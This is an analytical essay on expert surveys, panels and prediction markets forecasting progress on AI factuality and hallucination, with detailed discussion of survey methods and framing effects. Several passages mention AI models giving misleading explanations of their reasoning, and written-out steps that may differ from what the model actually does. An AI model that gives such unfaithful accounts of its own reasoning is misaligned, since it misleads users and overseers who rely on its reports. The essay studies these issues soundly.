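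The task about unsettled questions tests factuality the least. It has no answer key, so people have to judge whether an answer is good. A well-organized reply that sets out several views might impress them even if it includes an invented statistic about chiropractors. A careful grader would check the statistic, but the task description doesn't require it.

A researcher could therefore have expected AI to beat experts at looking things up by 2025 and still have disagreed, in AAAI's survey, that factuality would soon be solved.

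### How three numbers become a forecast

Grace and colleagues calculated the published date for each task by combining two kinds of response with equal weight. Half of the respondents answered fixed-probabilities questions, estimating how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-years questions, usually estimating the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Fixed-years questions tend to produce later forecasts.

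In either format, a respondent supplies three points on a curve that shows how the probability rises over time. To fill in the rest of the curve, the team fits a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves that start at 0% on the day of the survey and rise toward 100%. The probability that a task is feasible within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer searches for the values of k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the respondent's three points.

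When k is 1, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). If this curve reaches 50% at five years, θ is 5/ln 2, or about 7.2, and the curve reaches 75% at ten years. The 75% comes from the formula, and the respondent may never have thought about ten years.

The team then averages the curves. For each future year, it adds up everyone's probabilities and divides by the number of people:

F_avg(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

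The "50% year" is the year this average reaches 50%, even if respondents disagree widely. For example, if half of them see a 90% chance within five years and the other half see a 10% chance, the average is 50%, although nobody thinks the odds are even. The published range around each date, from the year of a 25% chance to the year of a 75% chance, therefore combines each person's uncertainty with the differences between people.

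Averaging probabilities also handles answers of "never" well. Grace and colleagues record "never" as 100 million years, so the person's curve stays near zero and lowers the average a little. Averaging the years themselves would give a useless result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows this with ESPAI's question about when machines could do every human job. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

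Adamczewski also found a flaw in the curve-fitting. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. When the fit is difficult, the curve tends to match two points and miss the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the averages hardly changed. Choosing the median instead of the mean made more difference. The median forecast gives lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later, although for the broad questions about human-level AI, both reach 50% in about the same year.

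About 200 of the 2,752 respondents who answered questions of this kind gave probabilities that fell over time, for example by rating a task as less likely to be feasible within 20 years than within 10. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

### The dates, and how they moved

The 2023 forecasts gave all three question-answering tasks a 50% chance by 2028 or sooner. Grace and colleagues plot the year each task reaches 50% in the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, with the spread around it, but don't print the numbers. Their chart does list the tasks in order of date. Factoid questions come fourth out of 39, open-ended questions eighth and unsettled questions twelfth. All three come before building a payment-processing website, which the forecast put at 50% by 2028.

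A related task is for an AI to explain a machine's moves in any computer game the machine plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". This is an easier standard than the one in the 2028 question, because an explanation can feel complete and be untrue. Respondents gave the task at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, but they still expected it later than any of the question-answering tasks, in 28th place on the list.

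Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait until AI could do each of the three question-answering tasks got shorter. Grace and colleagues tested these changes among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, comparing how many years they expected it to take for AI to have a 50% chance of doing each task. They used Yuen's test, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers so that a few replies of "never" can't decide the result.

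| Questions to answer | Reduction in years until a 50% chance | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily searchable factoids | 1.60 | −1.09 to 4.29 | 0.16 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2.25 | 0.19 to 4.32 | 0.04 |
| Questions without a settled answer | 5.00 | 1.11 to 8.90 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if opinion had not really changed. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, only the last two changes are statistically significant.

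Even those two are weaker evidence than they appear. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so a group that kept predicting the same date would have shortened its predicted wait by 14 months. After subtracting that, the change is about five months for factoids, a little over a year for open-ended questions and almost four years for unsettled ones. The confidence intervals for the first two then clearly include zero, and the third just reaches it. Grace and colleagues also ran the test on 32 tasks, so one or two would be expected to pass the cutoff by chance. Seven did, which is good evidence that opinion about AI moved but weaker evidence for any one task.

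A change in who was invited probably doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts reports that the 2022 survey went to about 4,271 authors, all from NeurIPS and ICML, and that 738 responded. But in 2023, authors from those two conferences gave dates for the three tasks within two months of everyone else's. A likelier cause is ChatGPT, which appeared between the surveys. It could write fluent, balanced answers to questions like the one about chiropractors, which may be why the forecast for unsettled questions moved most. The survey didn't ask people why they chose their dates, so this is a guess.

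Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already mastered them. Some of the dates respondents gave may therefore reflect what they had noticed more than what AI could do.

### The unpublished 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in the FAQ that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by January 2026 and does not appear to have published them since. The questions are almost identical across surveys, so the new answers should show whether researchers have become more hopeful about the explanations AI systems will give in 2028.

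These forecasts could have moved in either direction since 2023, when respondents answered before the release of DeepSeek-R1 and similar models that write out their intermediate steps. Someone who takes those steps to be the model's true reasons would probably raise their forecast, while someone who suspects that the steps can differ from what the model actually does might lower it after seeing how convincing the steps look.

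## Repeated expert panels and prediction markets

ESPAI asks nearly the same questions each time but invites a new list of authors. When its forecasts shift, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this ambiguity by surveying the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025, and members answer five or six questions about once a month. The institute plans to run it for at least three years and to start repeating questions in the second year.

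The institute also decides in advance how it will settle each question. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), each LEAP question has a date and, where possible, a data source for settling it, such as a public table of test scores. Where no such source exists, the institute can use the panel's own answers on that date. By contrast, nobody can mark the AAAI respondents right or wrong, because "soon" has no date.

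Clear rules make it possible to pay people for being right. For yes-or-no events, LEAP uses the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a panelist believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The penalty will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the panelist expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

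Only the first term on the right depends on the answer, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score on average. But a large prize for the top scorers can tempt people into extreme forecasts, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, and a score that arrives in 2031 probably motivates people less than one that arrives next month.

LEAP includes both short-range and long-range questions, so that readers can judge members' forecasts for 2030 and beyond partly by their early results. In one early result, the median expert underestimated progress on a hard coding test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

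### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and listed four kinds: computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and research staff at think tanks. It found the computer scientists mainly through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and the industry group through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies. Invitees could also recommend others. To avoid a panel of like-minded colleagues, the institute asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

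In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. More than half are economists or policy specialists, whereas the AAAI survey and ESPAI mostly reached AI researchers. Economists are less likely than AI researchers to know how developers might reduce false statements, but they may have a better idea of how much harm those statements cause.

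Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists for the four groups, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The panel's other members presumably came through recommendations and other routes. ESPAI's response rate was about twice as high, but its respondents finished in about 16 minutes, while LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year.

So few people accepted that those who did may differ from those who didn't, and in two respects they clearly do. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. The institute defines such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded.

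The institute corrects for this by weighting responses. If a group makes up 28% of respondents but should make up 14%, each of its members counts half as much, and everyone else counts about 1.2 times. The institute repeats these adjustments for age, experience, education and several other traits until the panel resembles the list of invitees. It also gives each of the four kinds of expert a quarter of the total weight. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting hardly changed their results, which is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, a researcher who finds chatbots' mistakes exasperating may be more or less willing to join than a colleague of the same age and employer who doesn't.

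LEAP also lets readers compare different kinds of experts, which the published AAAI results on factuality do not. Across all the topics in the first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence that people inside AI companies don't expect a very different future from other experts. But several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the forecasts leave out some of what insiders know.

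Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer the same questions. The superforecasters earned that name by making unusually accurate predictions, mostly in tournaments about world politics. Many of the public participants had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. In the first three surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with the AI experts, though they expected slightly less progress overall. This agreement is some evidence that the experts' forecasts of rapid progress don't just reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

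### Will experts still call hallucination a serious limitation?

In the first survey, members described in their own words the main "cognitive limitations" of AI in 2025 and those they thought experts would name in 2030. The institute grouped their answers into seven limitations for the second survey. Hallucination was one of the seven, but the question's instructions had given it as an example, so its inclusion is weak evidence that members would have raised it unprompted.

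The second survey ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They estimated what percentage of LEAP's experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that each item is a serious limitation of the most advanced AI systems. In the survey, a limitation is serious if it still constrains the systems' economic value or real-world impact.

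| Limitation | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-monitoring and no learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Trouble with the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Poor performance on unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination or inaccuracy | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside math and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Trouble working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
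| No long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

The list described hallucination as giving "plausible-sounding but incorrect or fabricated information", which is close to what AAAI means by a failure of factuality. The median expert expected 35% of the panel to call hallucination serious. A quarter of the experts expected at least 60% to do so, and another quarter expected no more than 20%.

The 35% is a forecast of how a vote will split, not the probability that hallucination will still be a serious problem. Two experts could give the same forecast for different reasons. One might be certain that 35% of the panel will call hallucination a serious problem. The other might see a 40% chance that it remains a glaring problem, in which case 80% of the panel would call it serious, and a 60% chance that it has nearly disappeared, in which case only 5% would. The second expert's average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6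 × 5, which is also 35%. The institute confused these two kinds of forecast when reporting a different LEAP question, and it reworded its report after critics pointed out the mistake in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

To settle the question, the institute will ask the panel in January 2031 whether each limitation remains serious. Members must choose "agree" or "disagree", so the result won't have the AAAI figure's uncertainty about neutral answers. If the panel's makeup has changed by then, the institute will weight the votes to match the original.

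Panelists vote on the question they forecast, so they could vote strategically to improve their own scores, but one vote among 277 moves the result by less than half a percentage point, and the institute plans to use a scoring method that rewards honest votes. A bigger problem is that the meaning of "serious" may shift. If hospitals and courts rely heavily on AI in 2030, a rare false statement could do more economic damage than a common one did in 2025. Panelists might then call hallucination serious even though models hallucinate much less. Or models might still make plenty of errors, but panelists might call hallucination a minor limitation because users have learned to work around it.

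LEAP's result is compatible with the AAAI survey's, in which around 60% of respondents doubted that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved, though it can look more hopeful. A person can expect false statements to continue past 2030, and so doubt that the problem will be solved, while expecting most experts to see them as a manageable nuisance by then. LEAP's experts were also looking more than five years ahead, which many people would not call "soon".

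Across the limitations, the public's median forecasts ranged from 25% to 35%, while the experts' ranged from 20% to 55%. This doesn't necessarily show that the public is more optimistic about AI, because respondents had to guess what a group of specialists would think five years later, and many may have had little basis for distinguishing between the limitations.

### Why panelists disagreed about hallucination

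Many panelists with low forecasts argued that models already hallucinated much less than they used to. They expected further gains from searching for documents before answering, sending questions to other software, and running a separate check on the finished answer. One panelist mentioned constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model may choose from. For instance, a legal research tool could restrict a model to citations found in a database of real cases. Others thought users would get better at phrasing their requests.

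Several panelists with high forecasts replied that hallucination would remain a recognized constraint even with such tools, especially in medicine and law. The two sides were partly talking about different uses, and a panelist's vote in 2031 could depend on which use comes to mind.

Panelists also disagreed about how to overcome AI's limitations in general. Some thought that more computing power, more data and better training would do it, while others wanted "entirely new architectures". New architectures had also been the AAAI respondents' first choice for research on factuality.

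The top item in the table, which LEAP calls "limited metacognition and continual learning", also bears on factuality. It includes failing to notice one's own errors and not knowing when to ask for help or defer. A model needs to recognize its errors and limits to be well calibrated and to abstain when it should. Experts expected 55% of the panel to call this limitation serious, 20 points more than for hallucination. Many were emphatic about it. One saw no way to fix it through reinforcement learning and wrote that "serious fundamental advances are needed."

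Models in 2030 could hallucinate less even if their confidence is still a poor guide to whether they are right, because they could use the tools that the optimists listed. For example, a chatbot that looks up every citation in a database can correct a wrong one even when its confidence in it was high. This works only where there is a reliable record to check against, so it helps much more with case law than with, say, the motives of a minor historical figure. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may also come from how the institute grouped the limitations. The item that covers poor calibration also covers the inability to learn new skills after training, and some experts may have had that in mind instead.

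### Unreliability as a barrier to adoption

The third survey included a question closer to trustworthiness as a whole. Panelists predicted what share of LEAP's experts will say, at the end of 2030, that each of nine factors significantly slowed AI adoption compared with expectations in 2025. One factor was "lack of reliability", which covers hallucinations, unpredictable behavior, systems that people can't interpret, and results skewed by biased training data. It therefore includes problems with factuality, understandability and, at least in part, robustness.

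The median expert expected 40% of the panel to name unreliability. Only the difficulty of fitting AI into companies' existing systems and routines scored as high. The middle half of the experts' answers again ranged from 20% to 60%. Superforecasters gave similar answers, but the public's median was 25%.

The small gap between 40% and the 35% for hallucination doesn't show that experts were more worried about trustworthiness than about factuality. The adoption question covers the whole period from 2025 to 2030, so if unreliable systems put off many customers in 2026 and developers fixed them in 2028, a panelist could still say that unreliability had slowed adoption. Companies might also adopt unreliable AI as fast as anyone expected, in which case unreliability would not count as a barrier.

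The reasons were much the same as before, and some of the comments that Murphy and colleagues quote match their quotations on hallucination word for word, so the two results are not fully independent. Some arguments were new. One panelist thought that GPT-5, released by OpenAI that summer, had already reduced hallucination a lot, while another cited research that puts a statistical lower limit on such errors. Others expected designers to adapt, because designers who know how often a model errs can make each product accurate enough for its purpose. Adoption could then proceed even if factuality remained unsolved.

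### Forecasting sites and markets

Forecasting websites update their predictions far more often than panels do, because users can change their forecasts whenever news arrives. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) is one of the few questions about hallucination that have been settled. It opened in June 2023, with GPT-4 as originally released as the baseline. The deadline was June 30, 2025, and the answer was no. The combined forecast from 65 people stood at 10%.

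That figure overstates how well the crowd forecast the outcome. Metaculus also publishes a score for the crowd's forecasts over time, based on the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Someone who says 50% throughout scores 0. The crowd scored −85.7, the same as someone who had given "no" a 28% chance throughout. At some point, then, the crowd must have given a fivefold reduction a probability of at least 72%, before it became doubtful. Models may still have improved, since a fourfold reduction would also have counted as "no".

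On Manifold, a prediction market, people bet on whether hallucinations will be "fixed" by the end of 2028. A "yes" share pays 1 unit if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 0.40 and a trader believes the probability is 60%, they expect an average profit of 0.20 from buying it. Such purchases raise the price and sales by doubters lower it, so the price is a rough estimate of the probability.

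The price on such a market should fall as the deadline approaches without a fix, because less time remains for one to arrive, so a fall need not mean that traders have become more pessimistic. Suppose a "yes" share costs 0.60 four years before the deadline, and traders think a fix is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it hasn't arrived yet. They then see a 40% chance of four years without a fix, which implies about a 63% chance of getting through each two-year half without one (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). If two years pass without a fix, the price should drop to about 0.37, even if traders still expect the technology to improve at the same rate.

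Manifold prices are weaker evidence about expert opinion than LEAP's forecasts. Anyone can trade on Manifold, so the traders are not a sample of AI researchers or of any other profession. They bet play money, which gives them some reason to be accurate, but less than real money would.

One person also decides whether hallucinations have been "fixed", a word as open to interpretation as "solved", so traders have to predict that person's judgment as well as the technology. The same price for a "yes" share can therefore reflect different forecasts of the technology. A share should be worth about 40% to someone who sees a 40% chance that false statements will become rare by the end of 2028 and has no doubts about the judge, but also to someone who sees an 80% chance of that happening and a 50% chance that the judge would then call hallucinations "fixed".

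## How question wording changes the answers

The AAAI survey, ESPAI and LEAP asked different people about different things at different times, so comparing their results can't show how much the wording mattered. A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from how a survey phrases a question rather than from what it asks. Measuring one requires an experiment in which researchers split one group at random and give each part a different version of the question.

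### Dates or probabilities

ESPAI ran this experiment on all its timing questions. In 2023, software assigned half of the respondents to fixed-years questions and half to fixed-probabilities questions for the whole survey. One question was about human-level AI, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave it the same chance of arriving within 17 years.

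Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, with more than 800 answering in each, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The format almost certainly doubled the predicted wait. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The 34 and 17 years come from fitted curves, but the effect is visible in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated:

| Fixed years: the chance within ... | Median answer | Fixed probabilities: the wait until ... | Median answer |
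|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | a 10% chance | 5 years |
| 20 years | 30% | a 50% chance | 20 years |
| 40 years | 50% | a 90% chance | 50 years |

The median chance of human-level AI within 20 years was 30% in one format and, in effect, 50% in the other. Narrower questions show the same pattern. The median person in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines would replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner.

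Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect, but the questions suggest some causes. A respondent who sees "10%, 50%, 90%" may assume that the chance will eventually reach 90%. A skeptic has to type "never" into a box meant for a number, but can enter 2% in the fixed-years format. The numbers in the question may also pull answers toward them, since a list that ends at 40 years makes 40 years look like a reasonable time to wait.

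The effect doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Each person got one of the two formats, and the median forecasts did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.88). This is somewhat surprising, because the fixed-probabilities format didn't allow "never" as an answer, which Dreksler and colleagues warn could have made its dates too early. The researchers' raw answers for 2100 do lean the same way as ESPAI's, with a median chance of 70% in the fixed-years format and 90% in the fixed-probabilities format. Because the effect varies between surveys, adding or subtracting a standard number of years can't correct a forecast for its format.

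Framing distorts comparisons over time less, provided that the wording stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the 2022 forecast of 37 years, which combined both formats. Researchers had therefore moved their forecasts closer, regardless of which number of years was right.

### Tasks or occupations

ESPAI's most famous gap is between the answers to two questions about when machines will outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could work better and more cheaply than humans at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. They were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

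The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations may not be due to that change of noun alone, because the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job may well give a later date for all jobs. The fixed-years versions also had different last dates, 40 years for tasks and 50 for occupations, because of an old mistake that the team kept for consistency. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

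They also asked respondents, less directly, how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered during their time in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24-year wait for tasks and far from the 93-year wait for occupations. The comparison is loose, since one area can reach human level long before AI as a whole does.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, none gave only the later date for occupations, and the other 13 gave neither. Adamczewski would rather publish one forecast that gives both questions equal weight, which reaches 50% in 2073. A single forecast is harder to quote selectively, but it hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers.

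### Percentages or odds

A survey about human extinction found a much larger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample example odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) points out this 750,000-fold difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. For existential risk from AI, Grace and colleagues describe the gap as almost a factor of a million.

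The follow-up changed the examples and the format at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One suspected the examples, because several were very unlikely events. Another attributed the effect to the format, since people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. An experiment could separate the two by pairing rare examples with percentages and everyday examples with odds. An institute employee commented that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought experts would be less susceptible because they already had views on the subject.

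Katja Grace gives further reasons for caution in AI Impacts' FAQ on ESPAI. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and thinks they must enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. She knew of only one survey that had found the effect, and it isn't clear that the lower answers are better.

This effect is probably minor for factuality, because it concerns events that people may regard as extremely unlikely, and few researchers would put the chance of much more factual AI at one in a million. It could matter if a survey defined "solved" as never making a false statement. Some respondents would then want to give a tiny probability, but they might not think of one when shown a percentage scale.

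Some changes in wording make little difference. ESPAI asked how much society should prioritize research on AI safety, and half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias. Their answers were practically the same as everyone else's. In another experiment, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, compared with 41% when the question included "within the next 100 years". This modest drop makes sense because the deadline excludes cases where the event happens later.

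### A share of votes reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who write up a survey. LEAP's first report, which Murphy and colleagues released on November 10, 2025, included a question with three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it could outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

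The average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. LEAP's 35% figure for hallucination is also a predicted share of votes.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. With figures like titotal's, suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average prediction for the vote is

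0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is her best answer because the institute penalizes squared error. If it penalized absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the result she considers most likely. Both answers differ from the 23% chance she gives to rapid progress.

Some panelists probably misread the question as well. It was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he answered with his own probability of rapid progress. By December 2, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That describes the question correctly, but it is still unclear which question each panelist was answering.

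The institute asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score. Karger added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about colleagues. titotal accepted the need for scoring but wanted the survey to ask for each panelist's own probability too. That seems right, since most readers care more about what experts think will happen to AI than about how they will vote. titotal also stressed that the dispute concerned only one of 18 questions.

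Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed considerable progress, so someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that fit. He thought the list may have made rapid progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Neither side could show how much the list had influenced panelists, because there was only one version of it. The author said LEAP was testing framing itself and would publish the results later.

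### What this means for factuality and trustworthiness

No published survey appears to have randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the question of whether factuality will be solved, so the size of the framing effect on that question is unknown. ESPAI came closest, because it randomized the format for its three tasks about answering factual questions, but Grace and colleagues published only dates that combine the formats. They have posted the anonymized answers, so anyone could calculate the difference between formats for those tasks.

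No one has tested the wording of the question itself, so the other experiments can only suggest which of its words matter. "Soon" is an obvious candidate, because respondents to the AAAI survey had to decide for themselves how long it meant. In ESPAI's fixed-years group, the median chance of human-level AI was 10% within ten years and 50% within forty. With the same forecasts, most of these people would probably have disagreed that human-level AI was coming soon if "soon" meant ten years, but they would have split about evenly if it meant forty.

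Replacing "solved" with a threshold would help only if the question also specified a measure. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the measure counts all questions or only those the model attempted. Experts who expect the same test results could still disagree about whether factuality will be solved if they have different measures in mind.

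Which systems the question covers also matters. ESPAI's respondents were more hopeful about "at least some" systems in 2043 than about "typical" ones in 2028, but the date and the description of a truthful explanation also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to any single change. Asking about "at least some" systems could raise the estimate on its own. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of building a system that explains itself truthfully. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same breakthrough, the probability is 30%.

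For factuality, the wording "at least some" would make the question almost trivial. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program that consults a database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would count as a success, and a programmer could build something like it today. People who ask whether chatbots will stop making things up want to know about the chatbots that they and their doctors use.

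Asking people whether they agree or disagree, instead of asking for a probability, loses the most information. Verbal probabilities lose less, but people understand words like "unlikely" differently. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that readers interpreted probabilities more consistently when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. ESPAI's 2028 question printed a range of numbers beside each phrase, which makes its answers easier to convert into an average.

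### Why 60% disagreement is not a 40% chance

In ESPAI's question about true reasons in 2028, 61% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", yet the average probability came to about 36%. To calculate it, take the midpoint of each range (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%), multiply it by the share of people who chose that range, and add up the results. Dividing by 1.01 corrects for rounding in the published shares:

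(0.26 × 5 + 0.35 × 25 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.05 × 95) / 1.01 ≈ 36%

Even if everyone meant the lowest probability in their range, the average would be about 25%. The average can be that high even when three in five people call something unlikely, because the minority's high probabilities pull it up.

The share of doubters does not determine the average probability. If the 61% had all meant 5% and everyone else had meant 50%, the average would be about 23%. If the 61% had all meant 35% and everyone else 90%, it would be about 56%. Subtracting 61% from 100% gives 39%, which is close to 36% only by coincidence.

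The AAAI result is consistent with an even wider range of average probabilities. If respondents disagreed that a solution was coming soon whenever they gave it less than a 50% chance, the average could be anywhere from 20% to almost 70%. It would be 20% if the 60% who disagreed all thought a solution impossible and the other 40% all gave it even odds. It would be almost 70% if those who disagreed were all just below 50% and the rest were certain of success. So 60% disagreement doesn't mean that researchers saw a 40% chance of success, or even that their average probability was below 50%.

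The real average was probably not near either extreme, because few groups are so neatly divided. But the published figures can't narrow it down much further.

### A better question

A survey could avoid most of these problems by describing a test that somebody will actually run. For example:

> In December 2030, independent testers will collect 5,000 short, checkable factual questions that people recently asked chatbots. They will ask the free version of the world's most-used chatbot each question once, with web search on. What is the probability that the chatbot will answer at least 90% of the questions and get at least 99% of those answers right? "I don't know" counts as no answer. A wrong answer counts as wrong even if the chatbot says it is unsure.

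The question replaces "soon" with a date and "solved" with two percentages. It specifies the most-used chatbot, so a specialized program's success wouldn't count. Testing the chatbot on real users' questions is also fairer than testing it on trivia chosen because chatbots get it wrong.

The rule on abstention stops a chatbot from passing by answering only the easiest questions. A chatbot that declined about half the questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini does, would fail however accurate its answers were. But a chatbot may decline one question in ten, so the test doesn't force it to guess whenever it can't answer.

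With 5,000 questions, chance has only a small effect on the measured error rate. A chatbot that answered 4,500 of them could make at most 45 mistakes and still pass. If its true error rate were exactly 1%, its measured rate would usually fall between 0.7% and 1.3%, so it could pass or fail by chance. But a chatbot with a true error rate of 2% would almost certainly fail.

The 99% threshold would be too low for a lawyer who files citations without checking them. The survey could ask for probabilities at 95%, 99% and 99.9% so that readers can pick the standard that suits their use. It would need separate questions about long answers, where one false sentence among fifty true ones is easy to miss. It would also need questions about other parts of trustworthiness, since a chatbot could pass this test and still give misleading explanations of how it reached its answers.

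The same survey could measure the framing effect, which nobody has measured yet. A random third of respondents would get the question above. Another third would name the years in which the chance of passing such a test reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, with "never" as an option. The last third would first say whether they agree that factuality will soon be solved, then give a probability for the 2030 test. The probabilities from those who disagree would show how likely people think success is when they reject the word "soon".

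## How experts' earlier AI forecasts turned out

LEAP's question about hallucination won't resolve until 2031, and few other dated forecasts about factuality have come due. Experts have made many more forecasts about AI capabilities, and they often underestimated progress. It is less clear whether they also underestimate progress on factuality, because two predictions about hallucination that have come due were too optimistic.

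### Scoring a forecast

LEAP uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and a forecaster has to score below that to show any skill.

The publication AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that makes a short example. Among other things, it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average score is

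((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The forecasters leaned the right way on two of the three questions, but they lost more on the third than they gained on the other two. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

A Brier score like 0.26 means little to most readers, so the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a percentage version, the Brier Index, in March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always answers 50/50 scores 50% on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion doesn't change forecasters' rankings.

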